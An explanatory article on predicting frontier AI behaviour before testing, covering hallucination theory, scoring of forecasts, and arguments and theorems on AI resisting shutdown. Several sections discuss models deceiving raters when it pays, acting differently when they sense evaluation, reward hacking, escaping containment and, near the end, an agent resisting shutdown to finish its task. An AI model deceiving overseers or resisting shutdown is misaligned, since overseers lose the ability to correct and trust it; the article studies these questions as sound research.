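# Predicting how frontier AI systems will behave when controlled experiments are not possible

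## Why AI behaviour is often predicted without experiments

Predicting the behaviour of an AI system means stating in advance whether it will do something, how often and in what circumstances. The stakes are highest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because companies offer them to very many people and increasingly let them act on computers unattended. People make most predictions about these models without controlled experiments. They reason from how developers built and trained a system, extend past trends, or study how earlier systems behaved in use.

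When a company is deciding whether to replace its widely used chat model with a new one that the public has never tried, it would like to know, for instance, how often the new model will claim to have looked something up when it did not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem from inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The tests that developers usually run before a release consist largely of prompts chosen for being difficult, dangerous or adversarial. These tests are useful for finding out how a model responds under pressure, but if it fails on 40 of 100 hostile prompts, nobody can work out from that how often it will fail on ordinary requests.

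Nobody can look up a model's behaviour in its design either. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step, first to make the model better at predicting text and later to make it produce answers that people or automatic graders score highly. The model gains abilities in this process that nobody programmed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, note in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. Deployment is the use of the finished model by real users or for real work, including work inside the company that made it.

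A controlled experiment changes one condition, holds the others fixed and compares the results. Here the company would randomly assign users to the old model or the new one over the same weeks and count the false claims in each group. But giving users the new model is already a release, so the company would learn the answer only after making part of the decision. A trial on a small share of users is still sensible when the fault is common and mild, but other cases do not allow even a small trial.

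### What rules an experiment out

Some systems cannot be tested because they do not exist yet. A government drafting rules for models two years away can only infer their abilities from those of existing models. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual method, which is to look for a precursor (a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one) and stop when it appears. This works only if the precursor emerges early enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice. Developers also accept that some systems may be unsafe to create, even for testing, because a thief could steal the model or the model could break out of the environment that contains it.

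In other cases the system exists but the forecaster cannot access it. Outside researchers usually lack the private records of what users ask and what models answer, and they cannot assign users to models. Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand prompts, but it will occur regularly in a service that handles many millions of conversations.

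Some experiments would cause the harm they are meant to predict. Proving by experiment that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon would require letting an amateur make one. Evaluators use harmless proxy tasks instead. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model that fails it must also fail the real task. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators with enough expertise might justify this assumption for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that does not need the skill the proxy tests.

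*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines failures that cannot be undone. AI alignment is the work of giving AI systems aims that people would endorse, and a common warning in the field is that it has to succeed on the "first critical try". Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first moment when an AI system, or a group of them, could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, safety depends on how the system uses that ability, and a failed test cannot be repeated. But he notes that some critical tries carry little risk. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. Engineers can also prepare for a critical try, as they did for the Moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt after work in lower-stakes settings that resembled it closely enough. His main concern is whether safe trials with AI can resemble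 the dangerous situation as closely.

*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who complains that the phrase plays down trial and error on the tries that are not critical. His complaint seems fair, because an irreversible event rules out only the final experiment. But the earlier experiments have gaps too. Carlsmith distinguishes a single system that could take over alone from many systems that could do so only by acting at around the same time. An evaluator who tests one agent by itself learns little about whether many would act together.

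A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues count this evaluation awareness among the central weaknesses of current pre-release tests, since the model may then behave differently from how it behaves with users. If it does, the test doesn't measure the behaviour the evaluator wants to predict, even when the evaluator has the model, the prompts and the time.

Developers could solve some of these problems by opening their records to auditors and paying for more test prompts. But nobody can measure a model that has not been built.

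### Where the predictions come from instead

Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that scientists predict either by deduction, through formal analysis, or by induction, from observed regularities. Deduction is hard to apply to neural networks because they are so complex, even though they seem ideal for it because they consist entirely of mathematics and code. They can have trillions of parameters in many layers of nonlinear functions, and they learn from messy data that do not satisfy the assumptions of a theorem.

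Deductions about AI behaviour therefore usually start from something coarser: structural features, meaning facts about a system's construction, training or situation, such as the score that training rewards or the tools within its reach. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a worked example in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*. Suppose human raters mark a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6. A deceptive answer earns 6.5 if the rater misses the deception and 1 if the rater catches it. With p as the chance of getting away with it, deception pays on average when

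6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6,

which comes to p > 10/11, or about 91%. On these figures training would favour honesty in a model that could fool raters 90% of the time and deception in one that could do so 92% of the time. Steinhardt expects a smoother change in practice, because the odds of success vary from one input to the next. The derivation requires no observation of a deceptive model. It does require that training produces whatever behaviour earns the highest score, and that real raters hand out scores something like these. Every deduction of this kind carries over to a new system on the assumption that the listed features drive the behaviour and that nothing missing from the list matters more.

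Forecasts based on historical trends assume that whatever pushed the figures up in the past will go on doing so at a similar pace. For example, many forecasts rely on the fact that more computing power has tended to improve performance. Nguyen cautions that regularities in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which both pulls a stone to the ground and keeps the Moon in orbit. Barnett and Thiergart add that the forecaster has to track everything that contributes to ability, including data quality and changes in algorithms as well as computing power.

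Observational data are records of what AI systems did in use, collected without controlling the conditions. A developer can count how often its last model misled users and expect about the same rate from the next one, assuming that the new model will meet similar situations and respond to them similarly. Williams and colleagues avoid the second assumption by taking real conversations with an older model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. Their method still assumes that the new model will meet situations like those in the records. The records leave out business accounts, the Codex programming tool and any conversation with an attached file, so forecasts based on them apply most directly to the remaining chat traffic.

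### Steinhardt's anchors

Forecasters rarely state which of these assumptions they are making. In January 2022 Steinhardt published a series of essays on the habits of thought involved, beginning with trends. Steinhardt (2022) argues in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* that machine learning (ML) keeps producing emergence, meaning changes in kind that result from increases in scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. In another case, researchers trained small networks on certain mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 steps the networks answered every training example correctly but failed almost completely on new ones. Performance on new examples rose suddenly after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

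Steinhardt dates four such shifts: one around 1995, when cheap storage made learning from data practical; one around 2015, when computing power made deep networks practical; and two more in 2020 and 2021. The gaps between shifts have shrunk, and extrapolating that trend implies that trends will break more and more often, which is a reason not to rely on extrapolation alone.

Four dates are a small sample, and the author, who chose them himself, concedes that selection and recency have probably affected the list. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, disputes the premise, arguing that most abilities develop slowly and that sudden jumps may be artefacts of the metric. Suppose a grader gives credit for a ten-digit answer only when every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent.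 A model with 80% accuracy per digit then gets about 11% of the answers right, and a model with 95% accuracy gets about 60%. The gradual improvement would help a forecaster predict this jump only if they had been tracking per-digit accuracy beforehand.

*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) discusses which "anchors" forecasters can reason from, meaning classes of things broadly analogous to future AI systems. Most people use current systems, which Steinhardt considers a good starting point, but this misses abilities that appear only with scale. Others use humans, and expect future models to acquire whatever people do well and present models do badly. This doesn't show when those abilities will appear, and it invites anthropomorphism, which he thinks has a "mixed at best track record". One reader replied that the record supported the comparison with humans, since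 people who expected AI to resemble brains had foreseen both the success of neural networks and their need for lengthy training. Steinhardt answered that humans are a reference class with a single data point.

Steinhardt's third anchor is the ideal optimiser, an imagined system that pursues its objective perfectly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which turns the whole planet into paperclip factories after being asked for paperclips, is an example. Such thought experiments can reveal failures that no existing system exhibits, but they leave out most of what researchers know about neural networks, such as that training changes them smoothly and that they often generalise in natural ways. The resulting predictions are imprecise, and Steinhardt thinks that researchers who concentrate on this anchor tend to be too pessimistic.

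*Anchor weights for ML* gives the weights he uses himself: 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems such as brains and ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for humans. He would also accept swapping the weights for current systems and thought experiments. He calls a ratio of five to one in either direction indefensible, though he believes many people reason that way. A reader objected that such weights are hard to assign without a specific question, because future systems will probably resemble humans in some ways and differ in others. This is a good objection, and a reason to judge methods by how they do on particular predictions.

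### Scoring a prediction

The most basic thing to forecast is whether a behaviour occurs at all. Williams and colleagues check this first after a release, by looking for important misbehaviour that was missing from their list. For the behaviours on the list, they check whether each became more or less common as predicted, and then how close the predicted rate was to the real one. They measure closeness by dividing the larger rate by the smaller. If the true rate is 20 cases per 100,000 conversations, forecasts of 5 and 80 are both off by a factor of 4. To avoid dividing by zero, they add half a case to every count and one conversation to every total.

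They call this closeness of rates "calibration". Forecasters more often apply the word to probabilities. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Steinhardt gave a probability of more than 50% that emergent deception and emergent optimisation would both lead to reward hacking in future models, meaning that the models would get high scores in ways their designers did not intend. He was right to give a number, but nobody can establish calibration from a single outcome.

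All of these measures need a naive baseline, the simplest forecast that a method has to beat. For direction, it can be a coin toss. For rates, it is usually the guess that the next rate will equal the last one. Where behaviour barely changes between one model and the next, this guess is very accurate even though it requires no understanding of the behaviour, so a better method can be shown to be better only on the behaviours that changed.

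When a prediction is made also matters, because a flexible theory can be made to fit almost any result in hindsight. One of Steinhardt's rules is that an ability models lack is a good candidate to emerge if it would reduce their training error. The rule fits several past surprises, including arithmetic, but he showed this only after they had happened. It fits less clearly with the discovery that large models reason better when they write out intermediate steps, which he explained with another rule, that complex strategies overtake simple ones as models grow.

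In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured how much this kind of flexibility can change a result. The study tested language models for anchoring bias, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. It ran 2,430 versions of the test, which differed in such things as model family, prompt and treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported robust human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. In psychology, the cost of recruiting people limits how many versions researchers can try, but another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect any data.

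*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes eleven predictions about forthcoming models, which the researchers recorded on 25 May 2026, before collecting data on any of them. One was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 would score between 6.8 and 8.2 for restraint in giving advice. A score above 8.5 or below 6.5 would count as a refutation. Corrected data later invalidated the reasoning behind this forecast, because the preceding model turned out to have improved where the researchers had thought it got worse, but they left the forecast unchanged. The researchers kept the registry themselves and no third party can vouch for it, but readers can see what would have counted as failure.

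An outcome-blinded forecast is fixed before the forecaster looks at the results, but possibly after the events have happened, which makes it a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's main forecasts for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded. The team froze them before inspecting the usage data it had set aside for scoring, but the forecasts used a method that the team had changed after the model's release.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes using this sort of scoring to examine developers. In his main example, a developer submits a model to a regulator along with the results of its own tests. The regulator builds new tests in the same category, with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail to the developer without letting it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator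 compares these predictions with what the model does. Accuracy close to 50% would suggest that the developer poorly understands how its results carry over to new conditions, even if those results looked reassuring. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

A coin toss is a lenient baseline, because if the model passes nine tests in ten, a developer who always predicts a pass scores 90%. Chan also suggests a more demanding standard, a control group whose members know only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The direction of the errors also matters, since a developer who underestimates a dangerous ability may release something harmful. Heavier penalties for underestimates would tempt developers to overestimate every time, so Chan would have the regulator grade the reasoning along with the answers.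 He is unsure that the exercise is worthwhile, because a developer in doubt could run more tests instead of making predictions, and developers and control groups may all predict about equally badly.

Statistical methods, at least, can predict results on one test from results on others fairly accurately. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), researchers revealed a few of each newly released model's benchmark scores and predicted the rest using data on older models. The median error fell from 7.3 points with one known score to 2.4 with ten for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 12.0 to 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1. But the company with the unreleased chat model needs to use test results to predict how the model will behave with users, and a prediction evaluation measures skill at that only as far as the new tests resemble what users will do.

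## Factual errors deduced from how language models are trained

If a company understood how training produces mistakes, it could predict something about a new model's errors before testing it. Two groups of researchers have tried to make such predictions from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet. One deduction is about which questions will be harder for models than others, and the other gives a minimum rate of false statements.

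### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed an idea from biology, that an animal's abilities often reflect the problems its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Language models are first trained to predict the next word, a task called autoregression, so the researchers expected a model's behaviour to show traces of that task even when people use the model for something else.

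Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, the model has to find the most probable output, which is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text, whatever the input. When a task has exactly one right answer, as decoding a cipher does, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second should make no difference. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so several candidates remain and the more common text has an advantage. Suppose a coded word fits the correct answer "owl" 20 times better than it fits "own", but "own" is 100 times likelier at that point in the sentence. Multiplying the two factors then favours "own" by five to one. The researchers claim only that models' errors should follow this pattern, not that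 models perform this calculation.

From this they predicted that models would do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, and that likely inputs would also help, but less. They also expected models to do better on tasks that appear often in internet text than on equally simple tasks that appear rarely.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple procedure that leads to one right answer, such as reversing a list of words. The best-known result comes from rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping in unlikely words, and made a third by shuffling the words in each sentence of the second. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing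 a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The same letter-by-letter procedure decodes all three. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

GPT-4 also became less accurate on other tasks as the answers became less likely, but the size of the drop varied widely. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 53% at reversing word order, from 83% to 2% at swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, and only from 76% to 67% at forming acronyms. A forecaster could not have used the deduction to predict how large the drop would be on each task.

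The frequency of a task also affected GPT-4's accuracy. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in text about ciphers, partly because Julius Caesar used three. A prediction based on human ability would have been wrong, since a person who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two. Frequency does not fully explain the results, because a shift of 13 (rot-13) was by far the most common in the internet text the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on one or three.

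A comparison of sorting tasks supports the explanation. The same body of text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. The text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 correctly sorted 82% of number lists into ascending order and 80% into descending order.

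In all seven pairs of common and rare tasks, the models did better on the common one. Random guesses about which task they would do better on would be right for all seven pairs with a probability of 1 in 128. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, so the results are little guide to how often the effect matters in ordinary use. They also published their predictions together with the results, so the predictions are weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance. In a further test, the researchers predicted a specific error. They changed one word in each sentence so that a similar word was much more likely, and predicted that the models would write the more likely word. Both models wrote that word more often than the correct one. For a coded sentence about building a bridge "of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own".

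### The same tests on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial with rewards for good results) to work through intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, reasoned that the new training might have removed the effect, or that the effect might have survived because o1 had probably also learned to predict the next word. Their approach did not predict which of these had happened.

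o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no narrower than GPT-4's. o1 showed almost no advantage on common tasks, doing about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. Scores close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 again sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The researchers also counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in o1's hidden reasoning. o1 formed 100% of common acronyms and 99.9% of rare ones correctly, but needed far more tokens for the rare ones.

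These figures come from older models, and no one seems to have repeated the full experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest later evidence is *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which presents a method for generating better task instructions and tests it on shift ciphers. The instructions helped most on the less common shifts, where models had more room to improve. They also raised the scores of two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini on its low setting and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. If current frontier models decode simple ciphers almost perfectly, researchers would need harder tasks, or token counts instead of accuracy, to detect the effect.

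McCoy and colleagues predicted only the direction of a difference in difficulty. They state that their claims take the form "X is harder than Y" and never "models can't do X". The prediction could therefore still hold if better models raised every score. However, it is of limited use to a company that needs to know how many wrong answers its users will get.

### A lower bound on false statements

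In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried to derive the rate at which models hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It divides the plausible statements a model might produce into a set V of valid ones, including "I don't know", and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the number of statements in each set. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model, because real text does contain errors and a model may copy them. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, assigns every statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E, or how often it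 produces a false statement.

The same model can also serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The classifier's test is half valid statements from the same source as the training text and half errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Let c be the classifier's error rate on this test.

It can go wrong by accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as large. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to c.

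It can also go wrong by rejecting a valid statement. Suppose that a share b of the training source consists of statements at or below the threshold. Valid statements are half the test, so these rejections add b/2 to c. A calibrated model gives about the same total probability b to everything at or below the threshold, and δ stands for any difference. Valid statements can account for only a little of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|. At least b − |V|/|E| − δ must therefore fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives

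err ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

For example, suppose the training text never mentions a particular person's birthday, and ignore the option of answering "I don't know". Of the 365 possible statements, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong about the valid half of the test and right about the other half, so c is 0.5. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%. With spelling, by contrast, a good model can tell valid from invalid by learning a pattern, so c is small and the bound is low.

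The bound matters only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should make it small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the training text. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest would reduce the penalty. Training should therefore bring δ close to zero. This fits OpenAI's finding that, before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right.

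### Facts that appear once

A forecaster rarely knows c, so the researchers looked for something countable in the training text. They considered arbitrary facts, for which every possible answer is equally likely beforehand and no other fact gives a clue. Birthdays nearly fit this description. The count relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. In this method, the share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new.

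Suppose one fifth of the birthday statements in a model's training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about one fifth of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday the text never gave. A calibrated base model will still give dates for these people about as often as its training text gives dates, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude, in their example, that the model hallucinates on at least 20% of birthdays. The expected errors concern the people whose birthdays are missing from the text. The birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may have memorised them.

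The full theorem includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. For birthdays, m is 364. With s at 0.2, δ at zero and 100 million statements, the minimum is about 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With a million statements it falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and rules nothing out. So the figure of 20% is an approximation for very large collections of text. For those it is a good one, because the researchers also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about 20%.

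In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, calibration worsened and in some cases the hallucination rate fell by half. The formula allows for this, since greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

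The theorem is less informative about other kinds of fact. Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so s is about zero and the bound is uninformative, although models do rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, on publishers' pages and in CVs, but models have been notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. This may well be right, but it is a separate explanation, and nobody would have predicted the problem from the once-seen count. The invented references don't contradict the theorem either, because it only sets a minimum error rate.

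### What changes after pretraining

The assumptions start to fail for the models most people use, which have gone through further training. In that training, developers reward good answers instead of a close match to existing text, so δ can grow. In the birthday illustration, suppose the training text had "I don't know" one time in ten. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Its δ would be 0.9, and the bound would drop below zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

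Search also weakens the once-seen result, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need the date to be in its training text, though it still needs some page to have the right date. The researchers think their general analysis applies to models with search too, but a count of training facts no longer measures what such a model is missing. Many facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. Someone's name and career give clues to the decade and country of their birth, so a model can do better than a random guess.

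If further training could remove most false statements, something else must explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know" when unsure. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions such a reply could still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

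Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question once as written and once with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, questions as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, questions as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
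| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the questions as written, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Adding one instruction raised GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong answers from about 21% to 77%. The model's knowledge was the same in both runs, so a forecast of its error rate based on what it had learned in training would also have needed to predict when it would decline to answer.

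The researchers propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 75%. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating the rules made the models abstain more often, but with penalties of three or nine points, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

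Another experiment tested a simple safeguard: a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On questions without stated rules, this reduced errors but cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard. The experiment shows that this incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped the models on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it left most SimpleQA questions unanswered, which is some evidence that a developer can resist the incentive.

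### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

The most current figures come from a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the benchmark, in which models answer factual questions from professional and academic fields without searching. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. By September 2026 the top score on the Artificial Analysis board was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

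The published scores can also be used to calculate how often a model gave a false answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the September board, answered 67% of questions correctly and had an index of 43, so it was wrong on about 24% and abstained on about 9%. In April, Artificial Analysis had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 57% correct with an index of 20, so it was wrong on about 37% and abstained on about 6%. Both models gave false answers far more often than they abstained, but the questions are meant to be hard, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary conversation.

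Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. Because this leaves out correct answers, the rate is not directly comparable to err in the theorem, which is the share of false answers among all answers and abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of roughly 73%, but its rate comparable to err is 24%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, because it almost always abstains when it cannot answer correctly.

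Other tests confirm that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each abstained on about half of the questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six smaller open models on terms and entities that do not exist, and found hallucination rates from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on invented subjects also tended to abstain more on real ones, so they withheld some useful answers.

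None of these rates can confirm or refute the lower bound. Outsiders do not know what share of facts appeared only once in the training text of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark questions are not a sample of that text, and both models have gone through further training. Definitions of an error also differ. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2024 theory that Kalai and colleagues built on, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could contain, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination by a model trained only on Wikipedia.

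For base models, Kalai and colleagues predicted a minimum error rate and more errors on rare arbitrary facts than on often-repeated ones. For the models people actually use, they predicted only that false answers would persist as long as the main tests rewarded guessing. False answers have persisted, but a forecaster who simply expected the next model to have the last one's faults would have predicted the same.

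## Resistance to shutdown deduced from the value of staying on

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to stop people from turning them off, whatever goals their designers had given them. The systems of the time were far too simple to behave this way, so there was no past trend to extend and the prediction rested entirely on its premises. Hallucination, by contrast, was already a familiar fault when researchers derived it from pretraining. Nick Bostrom gave Omohundro's argument its best-known form in 2012.

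### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom's argument concerns instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with many different final goals. Money is an instrumental goal for people, and continuing to run is one for an AI system. Suppose a company tells an agent to book 40 hotel rooms for a conference, and someone turns the agent off after 25, leaving 15 unbooked. A shutdown halfway through booking flights or checking a proof would also leave the task unfinished. The agent can prefer staying on without fearing death, simply by comparing how many rooms it will book if it keeps running with how many it will book if it stops.

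The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays the argument out in three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Systems with those goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. Shutdown would end their operation, so they are likely to avoid it.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, but step 2 follows from it only if the system chooses actions by their effect on its goals, understands that a shutdown is coming and what it would prevent, and has no other goal that outweighs the benefit of staying on.

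Thorstad focuses on this last premise. A system can have many goals, and one could be to respect people's wishes. Say the hotel agent counts each booked room as one point and disobeying a request to stop as a loss of 20. If it would gain 15 points by resisting, it lets people turn it off. If the loss for disobeying is only 10, it resists. Staying on helps it book rooms in both cases, so the prediction depends on how much the system values each goal, which the argument leaves out.

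Thorstad also notes that writers on existential risk use the argument to answer an obvious objection, that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. For that purpose, a system would have to resist shutdown even when its actions would lead to something like human extinction and people had asked it to stop. Many final goals would suffer badly from such a catastrophe, so the benefit of staying on is less clear there than in the hotel case. This is a good reply to the strong version of the prediction, but it does not rule out a weaker version, that some capable systems will sometimes resist shutdown to finish what they are doing. So far, experiments have tested only the weaker version.

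### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" with something they could count. They describe the world as a finite set of states, which an agent moves between by taking actions. A reward function gives each state a number and stands for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave.

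In a simple example, an agent chooses among four end states, one of which is shutdown. It can reach any of them in one step and then stays there forever. If it maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the reward of the end state matters. Suppose the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties never happen. Each end state then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. Shutdown has the same expected reward as any other end state, and the agent usually avoids it only because the other three all keep it on. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100.

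The theorem covers every way of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states, so it doesn't need independent draws. If there are four end states, including shutdown, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. Six put the 4 on shutdown and 18 put it somewhere else. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for any state in which an agent could remain forever. At least as many arrangements make it best to end up elsewhere as make it best to stay, and there can be more when there are two or more other places to stay. A shutdown state has no exits, so an agent that would do better elsewhere has to avoid entering it.

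In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who moves left at one point dies and reaches the "game over" screen, but a player who goes another way can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

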